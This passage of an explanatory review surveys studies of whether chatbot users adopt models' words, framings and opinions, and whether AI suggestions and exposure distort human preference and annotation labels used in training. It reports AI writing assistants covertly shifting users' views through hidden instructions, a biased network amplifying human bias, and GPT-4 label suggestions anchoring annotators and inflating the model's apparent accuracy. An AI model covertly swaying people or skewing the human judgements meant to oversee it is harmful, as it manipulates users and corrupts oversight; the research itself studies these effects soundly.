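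Blevins and Chen also counted pronouns differently. Blevins put all personal pronouns in one class and recorded only whether a message contained any. If a user went from "I need a shorter version" to "can you shorten it", Chen's count would show the change but Blevins's would not.

### Other countries and languages

*Shared Meaning, Separate Styles*, the largest study of this kind, covers 148,484 conversations from mainland China and Hong Kong. It reports that users and the model converged in meaning about 77% of the time, but that their language diverged about 57% of the time. They would tend to converge in meaning anyway because they are working on the same task. The divergence in language is more informative because it suggests that people can discuss the same subject as the model for a whole conversation without starting to write like it.

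In *Communication Accommodation Between Large Language Models and Users Across Cultures*, Chang and Wang (2025) tested whether a user's or model's use of a type of word helped to predict the other's use of it in the next turn. They used the PRISM dataset, in which 1,500 participants from 75 countries talked with models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. The participants also rated the models' answers, so they are the people whose convergence matters most for training.

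In the groups that Chang and Wang compared, models followed users much more often (64 to 72%) than users followed models (25 to 31%). Users from countries with a low acceptance of hierarchy were more likely to follow a model than users from the most hierarchical countries (31% against 25%). The conversations averaged only 3.4 exchanges, which left little time for either side to influence the other. Also, a word that predicts another word does not necessarily cause it.

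Chang and Wang also report that 59% of the word types with a significant result converged over time. The longer version of the paper, *Convergence, Reciprocity, and Asymmetry*, counts a type as converging if its similarity rose faster than the average for all types. Some types will always be above average, so the 59% does not measure how many became more similar in absolute terms.

### How much of the matching comes from the model?

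All these studies except the Chinese one measured how much each side adapted, and in each of them the model adapted more. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, tested mirroring in a more controlled way. They took conversations between people from DailyDialog, film scripts and radio interviews, removed one speaker's later turns and had sixteen open models write replacements. They could then compare each model's reply with the original reply at the same point.

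In 79% of the combinations of model and dataset, the model reused significantly more of the previous speaker's words than the person had. In 62.5%, it also matched the length of the previous turn more closely. The effect was generally weaker in models further trained to follow instructions than in models that had only learned to continue text, although the instruction-trained models repeated more names. Much of this mirroring therefore doesn't depend on training with human feedback, since learning to predict the next piece of text already favors reusing earlier words.

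Reply length complicates these comparisons too. Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, counted how many grammatical patterns from the previous turn reappeared in replies to the DailyDialog conversations. All the instruction-trained models reused more patterns than people did, but their replies also contained more grammatical structure, which gave them more chances to overlap. When Eberstadt held the amount of structure constant, the models no longer reused more than people did. Users still see the extra overlap, but it is weak evidence that the models are copying.

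Because chatbots usually mirror users' words, users probably have fewer new words to adopt. The computers in the older experiments often used a different term from the participant's, but a chatbot asked about "college" will usually say "college" too. Users are more likely to pick up a new word when the model introduces something they had no name for, or when it consistently uses a different term from theirs, as with "industrial action" in the train strike example.

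### Why fluent systems may have a different effect

People adopted older computers' words more readily than a person's because they doubted the computers would understand them. Chatbots now cope with misspellings, slang and half-finished sentences, so users have little reason for that doubt. Blevins proposes that an incoherent system disrupts people's normal habits of conversation, but that once a system is coherent enough, people adapt to it as they would to a person.

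An experiment on speech fits the idea that people no longer reuse a partner's language more when they believe the partner is a computer. Wu and Cai describe a study by Li (2025) in which participants talked with the same human partner, but some believed the partner was artificial. Those participants reused the partner's sentence structures less than the others did. In Branigan's typed experiments, believing the partner was a computer had increased such reuse when the verb was repeated. People's expectations of artificial partners changed between Branigan's experiments and Li's, but so did the medium, from typing to speech, so the comparison can't show that expectations caused the different results.

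A partner's behavior may affect convergence more than whether people think the partner is a human or a model. In *Human Alignment*, Cazalets, Janssens and colleagues (2025) had 20 people play a game in which two players each write down a word at the same time and try to arrive at the same word within 16 rounds. The partner was either another person or GPT-4o, and the researchers sometimes misinformed players about which it was. In successful games, players needed an average of 6.4 rounds with a person and 8.4 with GPT-4o. With GPT-4o, they also chose words that were less closely related to their partner's previous word. What players were told about their partner made no detectable difference.

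Cazalets and colleagues suggest that players noticed GPT-4o moving toward their words and let it do the converging. If so, users converge less when a model mirrors them. GPT-4o's unusual word associations might also have slowed the games down, and the researchers acknowledge that they couldn't fully separate the two explanations.

People may also find it hard to form a conceptual pact (the temporary agreement on a name that Brennan and Clark described) with a model that doesn't keep to it. Zeng, Li and colleagues, including Brennan, tested this with GPT-5.2 in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026). In each of four rounds, one partner described 12 baskets in order over text chat, and the other had to pick them out of a larger set. None of the baskets had an obvious name.

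Pairs of people started at 80% accuracy and rose to more than 90%, while their descriptions became shorter. One pair settled on "scary rodent" for a basket. When GPT-5.2 gave the descriptions to a person, accuracy started at 85%, then fell by about 15 percentage points a round. The model kept adding new words to descriptions that had already worked, and sometimes took the baskets in the wrong order. When a person gave the descriptions to GPT-5.2, accuracy did not improve either, and the pairs needed far more words than two people did.

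Zeng and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off to get quick answers, and they tested only one kind of object. In a few extra games between two copies of the model, performance did not improve steadily with more reasoning. Their result applies mainly to names that two partners have to invent. Most words a user might take from a chatbot are ordinary ones already in both vocabularies, and the user can adopt them without the model having to keep track of an agreement.

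Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues found, in *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?*, that students of German reused an AI's grammatical patterns more often than a classmate's, even after accounting for how much more the AI talked. The 78 university students looked for differences between two pictures, once with a classmate and once with a voice system built on an OpenAI model. The AI's sentences were very regular, which may have made the patterns easier to pick up. It also spoke better German than a classmate, and language learners have good reason to copy a fluent speaker.

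Pearson's results counted against the idea that people treated older computers as authorities on the right word, but people might be more inclined to treat better systems that way. A rater new to contract law or database design is in much the same position as the students, and may learn something about the subject along with the word. The students' satisfaction with the exercise depended on how fluently they had spoken, not on how much of their partner's language they had reused. This is slight evidence against the idea that people rate a conversation more highly because they converged with their partner.

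### Words that leave the chat

If people keep using a model's words after a chat ends, a rater may bring those words to the next task, even one that involves no conversation. The best-known evidence comes from scientific writing, and Chen and colleagues summarise two studies of it. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Dmitry Kobak and colleagues, 2025) found that words typical of language models, such as "delves", appeared up to 28 times as often as expected in biomedical abstracts. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Weixin Liang and colleagues, 2025) estimated that up to 17.5% of computer science abstracts showed signs of a model's involvement by early 2024.

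These figures measure how much text models have helped to write. They don't show that scientists have changed their own vocabulary, because an author can accept a paragraph containing "delves" and never use the word again. Speech is a better test because speakers usually choose their own words, although a lecture or podcast may follow a script that a chatbot helped to write. Chen and colleagues cite causal evidence that contact with language models has changed how people speak. They leave open whether the changes they observed within a conversation last after it ends. Finding out would require following the same users over time.

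People who don't use a chatbot can also pick up these words from articles, emails and colleagues who use one, which makes it harder to find raters with no exposure. Even in a randomised experiment, both the people who talk with a model and those who don't may already use some of its vocabulary. Comparing the two groups would then measure the effect of one more conversation, but could miss a shift that has already reached everyone.

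## Do users also adopt a chatbot's framings and opinions?

The second claim in the chain is that people take on a chatbot's framings and judgements as well as its words. Counting shared words can't test this, because a user can pick up the phrase "industrial action" from a chatbot and still side with the drivers. Psychologists of language have studied whether conversation partners come to see things the same way, but mostly in conversations between people. Other researchers have asked people for their opinions after contact with an AI system, usually without examining their choice of words.

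### From a white coat to a tie

Zhang and Cai (2026), in *Perspective Alignment in Dialogue*, tested whether speakers adopt a partner's way of looking at people. Mandarin speakers and an online partner took turns describing pictures of people so that the other could click on the right one. The partner described people by appearance instead of occupation, calling a doctor "the white coat", for example. As Wu and Cai recount, participants then did the same with new pictures, such as describing a lawyer as "wearing a tie".

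Participants who said "wearing a tie" were not just repeating "white coat". They had picked up a habit of mentioning one aspect of a person and leaving out another. This is a framing, because it didn't change the fact that the person in the picture was a lawyer.

One experiment compared a child partner with an adult, and the other compared a non-native speaker with a native one. Participants adopted their partner's perspective more when the partner was a child or a non-native speaker. This difference shrank but did not disappear when a staged technical fault kept the partner from hearing them. Zhang and Cai conclude that speakers adapt partly to be understood and partly without any such goal. If so, people should still adopt a fluent chatbot's framing to some extent, but less readily than they would adopt one from a partner who seems to struggle.

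People can also learn from others how far to go along with a partner. In a follow-up, *Overhearers acquire perspective alignment through observational prediction errors*, Zhang and Cai had 88 adults play a similar game with a recorded five-year-old. The participants then watched another adult play with the child. This adult followed the child's perspective on 78% of turns for some participants and 22% for the rest. Everyone then played with a new child. Those who had watched the more accommodating adult followed the child's perspective more than they had at the start (from 0.51 to 0.76 on the researchers' measure), and the others followed it less (from 0.59 to 0.24). Zhang and Cai infer that the participants had learned a general strategy, because priming by particular phrases would not carry over in this way.

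All these partners were, or seemed to be, human, but there is some evidence that people can also pick up framing from a machine. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, mention a 2022 study by Cirillo and colleagues in which people chose between a specific name and a broader category, such as "poodle" and "dog". People tended to match the level that an AI partner used. This is a very mild kind of framing, and matching it is very different from adopting an opinion.

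### Do shared words bring shared ideas?

One theory predicts deeper effects. In 2004, Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod proposed that two people understand each other when they form similar mental models of what they are discussing. They argued that when speakers converge at one level of language, such as words or grammar, they become more likely to converge at others, including meaning. Branigan and colleagues, who include Pickering, add that people who use the same expression for something will probably also take on its connotations. According to this theory, a user who starts saying "industrial action" as the chatbot does has moved a little toward the chatbot's view of the strike.

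The children who used "square" for different things are a counterexample, because they shared a word but not its meaning. Garrod and Aileen Clark suggested that children copy their partner's language by default, and as they grow up they learn not to when it would cause confusion. Adults might therefore be better at using a word without accepting everything it implies.

Laskowski's doctoral thesis, *The role of language in conceptual coordination* (2011), measured words and concepts separately. Participants sorted a set of items into whatever categories they liked and named each one, so Laskowski could compare both the categories and the names that two people chose. Even without any conversation, native speakers of the same language agreed on names much more than on categories.

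In a later experiment, pairs of people tried to sort items in the same way. Pairs who could talk matched their categories much better than those who could not. Another experiment varied whether partners saw each other's categories, the names for them, both or neither. Seeing the categories generally helped partners sort alike, while seeing the names did not, although by the end the pairs who saw both did best. Across the experiments with pairs, words converged more than concepts did, and under a wider range of conditions. Any long-term effects were much weaker.

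Laskowski's results suggest that sharing a label does little by itself to make people think alike, and that a full conversation does more. Chatbot users are more like the pairs who could talk, because they read explanations and can ask about them. But they have less reason to converge, since Laskowski's pairs were trying to agree and a user usually wants an answer.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

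Studies of writing assistants provide the best evidence that a language model can change people's opinions without openly trying to persuade them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences, in a simulated Reddit discussion, on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote without help. The other two used an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which suggested how the text might continue whenever the writer paused for three-quarters of a second. Writers could accept the suggestion word by word. For one of these groups, the researchers had set the model to argue that social media is good for society, and for the other, that it is bad.

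Afterwards, all participants completed a survey about social media, and 500 other people judged the opinions expressed in the texts. Both the texts and the survey answers shifted toward the assistant's side. The survey is the stronger evidence that participants' own opinions changed, because a writer could accept a convenient sentence without believing it, but had no assistant to go along with when answering the survey.

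A hidden instruction at the start was not enough to keep the model on its side of the debate. Its suggestions began to follow the writer whenever the writer argued strongly for the opposite view, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. In ordinary use, this mirroring might protect people with firm opinions from being swayed, but it would give less protection to people with no clear view. The researchers had also chosen a topic on which they expected few entrenched views, so the result may not apply to more divisive topics.

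Most participants did not notice the assistant's bias or its influence on them, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023). Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said that writing with the assistant "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded". The team found the same effect with a second topic but did not yet know how long it lasted.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues have since run two further experiments on more divisive questions, including standardised testing in schools, the death penalty and whether people convicted of serious crimes should be able to vote. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that the experiments had 2,582 participants, and that attitudes moved toward the assistant's position by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. That is a large shift for a short writing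 task.

These participants mostly did not notice the bias or any change in their own views. Naaman told Scientific American that people's attitudes still shifted when the team warned them about the bias, whether before or after the task.

PsyPost also reports that the shift occurred among people who accepted none of the suggested words. A model's text can apparently change what people think without appearing in what they write, so counting adopted words can miss its influence. However, these people chose to reject the suggestions and may differ from other participants. They might also have typed some of the model's words themselves, or made its points in different language.

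The views of people who accepted no suggestions also shifted, so the influence can't come only from writing the suggested words. Writing them may still have an effect, because psychologists have long argued that people partly infer their attitudes from their own behaviour. Someone who has just written three sentences in praise of social media may conclude that they like it. The suggestions may also have given people arguments they had not thought of, but the assistant had more influence than a static list did, according to PsyPost, which suggests that timing matters as well as content. A suggestion arrives just as the writer is deciding what to say next, and competes with their own ideas.

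Older research on reviews offers an even closer parallel to what raters do. Jakesch and colleagues cite work by Kenneth Arnold, Advait Bhat and others which found that a biased writing assistant may affect what people write in film and restaurant reviews. Like a preference label, a review records a person's judgement, though of a film or meal rather than of the assistant.

Naaman sees political risks in these small shifts. In Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, he points out that swaying only 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could change the result of an American election. A shift would have to last until polling day to affect the vote, but it could affect a preference label even if it faded much sooner, because raters often label an answer within seconds of reading it.

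### Learning a bias without any words

People can also absorb a bias from a machine without any conversation. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) report a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In the first, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces, each group for half a second, and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people said "more sad" 53% of the time.

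The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these answers. It classified 65% of new groups of faces as "more sad". To find out why it exaggerated the bias, they trained it on other sets of answers. When they switched 3% of the correct answers to "more sad", the network showed a bias of 3%. When they used random answers that leaned toward "more sad" by the same amount, it classified every group as "more sad". The random answers were unrelated to the faces, so the network could do no better than always giving the more common answer.

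Next, a new group of people did the task alongside the biased network. On each of 300 trials, they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could then change theirs. When the network disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time. Their initial answers are more revealing, because they gave these before seeing the network's judgement of the same faces. They initially said "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the network and 56.3% while working with it. Psychologists would usually call this a large effect (d = 0.84, where d is the difference in standard deviations). The share of "more sad" answers rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last.

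People who saw other people's answers instead of the network's did not become more biased, partly because there was less bias to learn. The people whose answers they saw had said "more sad" only 55% of the time. Participants' bias also grew less when the researchers told them that the network was a person than when they knew it was an AI.

Participants were often unaware of how much the AI had influenced them. Glickman and Sharot report similar effects in other judgements, including social ones, and with a widely used text-to-image system. They also found that people's judgements improved when they worked with an accurate AI, so exposure to a model can make a rater better or worse.

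The face experiment shows that a system can change how people judge new cases, as it would have to for a rater to carry a model's bias from one pair of answers to the next. But participants had only half a second to judge 12 faces, and Jakesch and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms influence people more when a decision is difficult or uncertain. A rater who has several minutes to compare two answers about a familiar subject should be harder to influence than those participants.

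### Users who saw themselves as more like the chatbot

Li and colleagues studied people's views of their own personalities, which they might be expected to hold firmly. They had 92 Americans chat with GPT-4o for 5 to 15 minutes. Half chose from a list of personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object. The others chose from impersonal topics, such as why cats are so popular on the internet. Before and after the chat, participants rated how well each of 20 traits described them, from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o completed the same questionnaire 100 times, and the researchers averaged its answers.

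The researchers added up the differences between each person's ratings and the chatbot's:

**distance = |difference on trait 1| + |difference on trait 2| + … + |difference on trait 20|**

Among people who discussed personal topics, the average distance fell from 4.19 to 3.83, which means the typical gap on each trait shrank from about 21 percentage points to about 19. The change in the other group was smaller and not statistically significant. Across both groups, people with longer conversations tended to move further toward the chatbot. Those who discussed personal topics also became slightly more similar to one another, as they had all talked with the same model.

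Two points per trait is a small change. Participants' ratings moved by almost eight points per trait on average between the two questionnaires, counting movement in either direction, so most of the movement did not bring them closer to the chatbot. The part that did might also have another explanation, which is that a pleasant conversation about their hopes made participants feel better about themselves. This would bring them closer to any chatbot that describes itself favourably. The experiment can't rule this out because all participants talked with the same chatbot. A chatbot with a different personality would provide a better test.

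People and the chatbot mentioned any of the 20 traits in fewer than 1% of conversation turns, so the chatbot did not cause the shifts simply by telling people what they were like. Of the 46 people who discussed personal topics, 33 said they had noticed no change in how they saw themselves. Li and colleagues describe the shifts as short-term but think they might build up over repeated conversations. They note that people's confidence in their own decisions can also move toward an AI's, and that some of that change appears to persist.

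The participants who moved closer to the chatbot also enjoyed the conversation more. This matters for feedback because users may give a thumbs-up partly because they enjoyed the chat. Li and colleagues propose that people who see themselves as more like the chatbot understand its personality better, so they feel that they share its thoughts and feelings and enjoy the chat more. Their statistical analysis fits this account, but enjoying the chat could also make people become more like the chatbot. The earlier experiment with students of German and a voice system found no such link between the students' satisfaction and the language they reused. Perhaps people enjoy a sense of shared outlook more than shared grammar, but the two studies are so different that comparing them gives only weak support for this.

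### When the chatbot argues openly

A chatbot can also change someone's mind by giving them reasons. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment with 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. Each person had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT about one of six economic policy topics on which they disagreed with most academic economists. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to persuade them of the economists' view while remaining truthful.

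Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw a blank screen. Another quarter read that AI models can have biases which their developers try to correct, with no mention of political direction. The other half read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the opposing political side. Half of this group also read about the political ties of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party. People who thought that ChatGPT was biased against their side were harder to persuade.

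A warning worked here, although warnings had failed with the writing assistants. One explanation is that people can discount an argument if they distrust its source, but only when they recognise it as an argument. A writer who accepts half a sentence from an assistant may experience it as their own thought, and so not discount it. But the warnings were also very different. Telling a Republican that a chatbot favours Democrats appeals more to party loyalty than a general caution about bias does. To find out which difference matters, researchers would have to give the same warning to people who argue with a chatbot and people who write with one.

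The warning in the persuasion experiment probably also kept some people from correcting a mistake, because ChatGPT was instructed to be truthful and to defend a position that most experts in the field accept. Persuasion by argument causes contamination only when the argument is misleading or when people accept it for reasons unrelated to its quality.

A borrowed framing is harder to assess in this way, because it may contain no claim for the rater to check. For example, "disruption to services" accurately describes a train strike, but a rater who has adopted that framing may prefer answers about timetables to answers about pay, and would have no particular reason to think that anything had influenced the choice. Branigan and colleagues report that participants questioned after experiments very rarely notice that they have copied the form of a partner's language, and only sometimes notice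 that they have converged on its meaning.

### Words and opinions in the same people

None of these experiments tested whether the people who adopt a model's words are also the ones whose opinions shift. Zhang and Cai measured how participants described other people, but not what they thought of those people. Li and colleagues measured how people saw themselves, but not whether they had started to write like GPT-4o. Glickman and Sharot's participants exchanged no words with the network.

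Studies of writing assistants offer the closest evidence. Jakesch and colleagues measured both the opinions in people's texts and the same people's attitudes afterwards. But the opinion in a text doesn't show whether the writer adopted the assistant's words, because someone can argue that social media is harmful in their own vocabulary, or use the assistant's vocabulary to argue against that view. Some people changed their attitudes without accepting any suggestions, which suggests that people can adopt a model's opinion without adopting its words, though adopting the words might still make a shift more likely.

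A direct test would give groups of people the same facts about the train strike in different words, then record which words they used and whether their opinions changed. If opinions differed between the groups, the wording must have caused it. It would be harder to show that adopting the words caused the shift, because people who already leaned toward the train company might be quicker both to say "disruption" and to lose sympathy with the drivers.

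## How far do annotators' labels move toward what a model shows them?

A model can influence a label most directly by suggesting one. Many research teams now have a language model label their texts and then ask people to check the labels, assuming that people who can overrule the model will catch its mistakes. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 annotators and found that the suggestions changed the labels a great deal.

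These were topic labels, not preference labels. The experiment is still relevant to the third claim in the chain, that labels shift toward what a model already does, because it compared annotators who had seen a model's output with those who had not.

### When a model suggests the label

Schroeder and colleagues asked annotators to label 200 quotes from group conversations in New York City about Covid-19 vaccines and community support. They recruited the annotators through Prolific, a site where people do paid research tasks. Community workers had drawn up 20 labels for the topics that came up, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. Five annotators read each quote and chose every label they thought applied.

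A control group saw only the quotes. Three other groups also saw the labels GPT-4 picked. The first group saw them on a line below the quote, after the words "Suggested tags". The second group also read on that line that the tags came from AI. The third group saw them already highlighted on the answer form.

The researchers then calculated what share of GPT-4's labels the annotators had also given. The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions:

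| Annotators who gave the label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The 38% comes from the group with highlighted labels, who had to undo a suggestion to reject it. Suggestions from a second model, Llama 3.1 70B, had somewhat less influence. Of the labels it suggested, 65% were each given by at least three annotators. Annotators rated the suggestions about equally helpful whether or not they knew these came from AI.

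Haste doesn't seem to explain the result. Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions took 66 to 79 seconds per quote, compared with 54 seconds in the control group, although they had to answer an extra question about the suggestions. They did no worse on test questions with clear answers. They reported understanding the task better and being more confident in their labels.

Schroeder and colleagues attribute the shift to *anchoring*, people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see, especially if it is plausible. Many of these labels were plausible for many of the quotes. When the researchers had earlier asked 15 people to label the same quotes without help, agreement was low to moderate, depending on the label. An annotator who is unsure whether a suggested label applies has little reason to reject it.

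### How one finding changed

One of the 20 labels, "Basing decisions on data", was for people who said that data had influenced their decision about the vaccine. Without suggestions, a majority of annotators gave this label to 4 of the 200 quotes, making it the rarest of the three personal motivations on the list, behind wanting to get back to normal (16) and not wanting to catch the virus (21). When annotators saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text, they gave it to 19 quotes, and it tied with getting back to normal for second among the three.

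A health department could conclude from the first set of labels that statistics persuaded hardly anyone in these conversations, and from the second that publishing more statistics might be worth the money.

The suggestions also made GPT-4 look much better at the task. Researchers often measure a model's accuracy by comparing its labels with the ones most human annotators chose. Schroeder and colleagues used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses labels or adds wrong ones. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions as plain text. GPT-4's own labels were the same in both comparisons, so the improvement came entirely from the change in the human labels. Llama's score rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79.

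### Were the new labels wrong?

The control group's labels may be wrong. Someone choosing from 20 labels can easily overlook one, and a suggestion may help them notice it. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators looked for clues about speakers in more than 10,000 examples, and saw a model's labels only after making their own judgement. The model's labels included clues they had missed, for instance that a person who says "Questo non sembra vegetariano!" ("This doesn't look vegetarian!") is probably a vegetarian. In the examples where the annotators and the model disagreed, the labels the annotators gave were usually right, but for many labels they had missed about half the cases where the label applied. They probably missed a smaller share in the examples where they and the model agreed.

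Some of the 15 extra quotes about data may therefore be real cases that the control group missed. If so, that part of the change would reflect better information rather than contamination.

Omissions are less likely to explain all of the shift. GPT-4 scored only 0.20 against the control group on "Health Education & Support", and Schroeder and colleagues suggest that it understood the label differently. The score rose to 0.76 when annotators saw suggestions, so they may have adopted the model's definition along with its labels. GPT-4 also agreed more with Llama (0.62) than with the control group. The two models may have noticed things that people missed, or they may have shared an interpretation of the labels that differed from people's. To find out, the researchers would need experts to read the disputed quotes without knowing which group had labelled them.

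### Why agreement stops being a sign of quality

Researchers usually treat agreement between annotators as evidence that their labels are reliable, because people who work separately and choose the same label were probably responding to something in the text. This evidence is weaker when the annotators have all seen the same suggestion from a model, since the suggestion could be why they agree.

Suppose five annotators, working alone, each have a 60% chance of giving a quote a certain label. All five will give it 0.6⁵ ≈ 8% of the time. If a model suggests that label, and each annotator accepts the suggestion half the time and otherwise judges independently, each has an 80% chance of giving the label, and all five will give it 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the time. Agreement rises even though nobody has read the quote more carefully, and it would rise just as much if the suggested label were wrong.

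In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people checked a model's sentiment and emotion labels for 40 text fragments. They agreed with each other, and with the model, 70 to 80% of the time, which the researchers found encouraging. The researchers then tried hiding the model's labels, but went back to showing them for the remaining 160 fragments. Because both people saw the model's labels in the first round, their agreement doesn't show how often they would have agreed independently.

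Preference labels have the same weakness. If all the raters on a project have been talking with the same model, they may agree partly because they have all read its output. A developer who measures label quality by agreement would then mistake the model's influence for an improvement in the labels.

### A suggestion is a stronger cue than a conversation

Schroeder's experiment measured the effect of suggested labels, not of conversation. A suggested label answers the question the annotator was asked, whereas a chatbot's use of the phrase "industrial action" doesn't tell the annotator which of two later replies is better. Conversation could therefore affect preference labels much less, or not at all.

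The annotators also got new suggestions with each quote, and the experiment did not test whether they kept labelling as the model did once the suggestions stopped. The influence would have to last in this way for an earlier conversation to affect raters' later labels. Glickman and Sharot did find a lasting effect of this kind in split-second judgements of faces.

### How firm is a preference?

An earlier conversation is more likely to influence a rater who has no firm preference between two answers. Several experiments suggest that many preferences are not firm.

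In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from a dataset that Anthropic had collected for RLHF. After half of the choices, a new page showed the chosen answer by itself and asked for a reason. On four of these pages per person, Wu secretly showed the rejected answer instead, under the words "You selected this response as the better one." Participants did not report the swap in 91% of cases, and 39 of the 50 never reported one.

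Psychologists call this *choice blindness*. In the original experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and a researcher used sleight of hand to give them the other picture. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports that people spoke up about the swap in 13% of cases and otherwise gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Some of Wu's participants did the same. One had picked an answer that traced the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed an answer that called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for its "specific and accurate information".

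But people may notice a swap without reporting it. In Wu's experiment, 34.5% of the written reasons fitted the answer the participant had originally chosen, even though the other one was on the screen. Only 21% clearly referred to the swapped answer, and another 35.5%, such as "Good response. I like it", were too vague to tell. Counting their answers to a later questionnaire, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes a similar gap in 87 adolescents, who reported about 10% of swaps at the time and about 55% later. Being asked may have led some to say they had noticed when they had not. But a paid worker also has little reason to mention what looks like a website error.

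Choice blindness suggests that many of Wu's participants had no strong reason for their choice, because a strong reason should have made the swapped answer stand out. It does not make preference labels wrong, since the swaps came after participants had chosen, and nobody swaps the answers in ordinary labelling. Participants also agreed with the existing labels in Anthropic's dataset only 56% of the time, when chance would have given 50%. In many of these pairs, the two answers may have been about equally good.

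The evidence is mixed on whether accepting a swapped-in option as their own choice changes what people prefer. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) cites studies in which people liked the swapped-in option more just after accepting it. But the influence did not last in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014). In that study, 88 people rated how likeable faces were and were later shown some of their ratings, altered by three points on a ten-point scale. They missed about 41% of the alterations. But when they learned that some ratings had been false and tried to recall the originals, they gave the altered rating only 3% of the time.

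### Asking the same person twice

Asking people to judge the same answers again is a simpler way to find out how firm their preferences are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before 68% of the time.

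The ten participants chose the same answer again 74% of the time when they had first called it "much better", and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers considered the "slightly better" choices too unstable to use for testing their reward model. With so few people, these figures are rough, and the difference between them could be due to chance. Some of the 32% of choices that changed may also have moved to the scale's middle option, "about the same", instead of reversing. Still, the participants were judging answers to their own questions, so they should have had clearer views than a paid rater has when judging answers to a stranger's questions.

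Some judgements of text are more stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they later saw 24 of the pairs again in reverse order, they gave the same overall rating to 16 of them, and the average change was a third of a point. People may judge similarity more consistently because it depends more on the text itself and less on what they want from an answer.

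### Answers without an opinion

Some unstable labels may come from people who have no preference. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people often gave unrelated answers to the same political question when asked again months later. Survey researchers call these answers *non-attitudes*. The person has no opinion but answers anyway, perhaps to cooperate or to avoid seeming ignorant.

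In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that RLHF data contains many non-attitudes. In PRISM, the dataset in which people talked with existing models and rated their answers, they found 44 cases in which the same person gave clearly different scores to the same answer to the same prompt. One participant wrote "Hello", and the model replied with a greeting and an offer of help. The participant scored this exchange 10 out of 100 on one occasion, 50 on another and 100 on a third.

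Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, because the content gave people no real basis for a preference. They classified 14 as *constructed preferences*, which people form when asked, from whatever comes to mind. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater was thinking about. The researchers based the categories on the content of the exchanges, so the classifications are informed guesses about what the raters were thinking.

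A second dataset, PluriHarms, contains people's ratings of how harmful requests to a chatbot are. When two requests meant the same thing but used different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 17% of cases. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100, the maximum, and rated a reworded version 0.

Less consistent raters also gave lower harm ratings, by about 13 points on average. Removing them changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. These raters pulled the results downward, which shows that inconsistency does not always cancel out. But the scale may partly explain the link between inconsistency and lower ratings, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing any large group of raters would also change some close verdicts. Ghafouri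 and colleagues leave open whether removing the inconsistent ones would produce a better reward model. The 18.6% does not show how many preference labels are wrong, because these raters scored requests rather than choosing between answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the raters' inconsistency, because people who passed attention checks were inconsistent too, and the inconsistency varied with the wording and type of content. The usual labelling method may also create some non-attitudes by making raters pick one of two answers. In the study of personal ChatGPT histories, people could instead call two answers "about the same", and they did so in 148 of 821 judgements.

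### Noisy and constructed preferences

A *noisy* preference is a settled one that a rater sometimes reports incorrectly, for example by misreading an answer or clicking the wrong button. A constructed preference takes shape while the rater is choosing, so it depends on what the rater happens to be thinking about. A label can contain a mixture of both:

**label = settled preference + effect of the setting + random error**

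The setting includes the wording of the instructions, the order of the answers and anything the rater has just read. Collecting more labels averages out random errors, but it does not remove an effect of the setting that all raters share.

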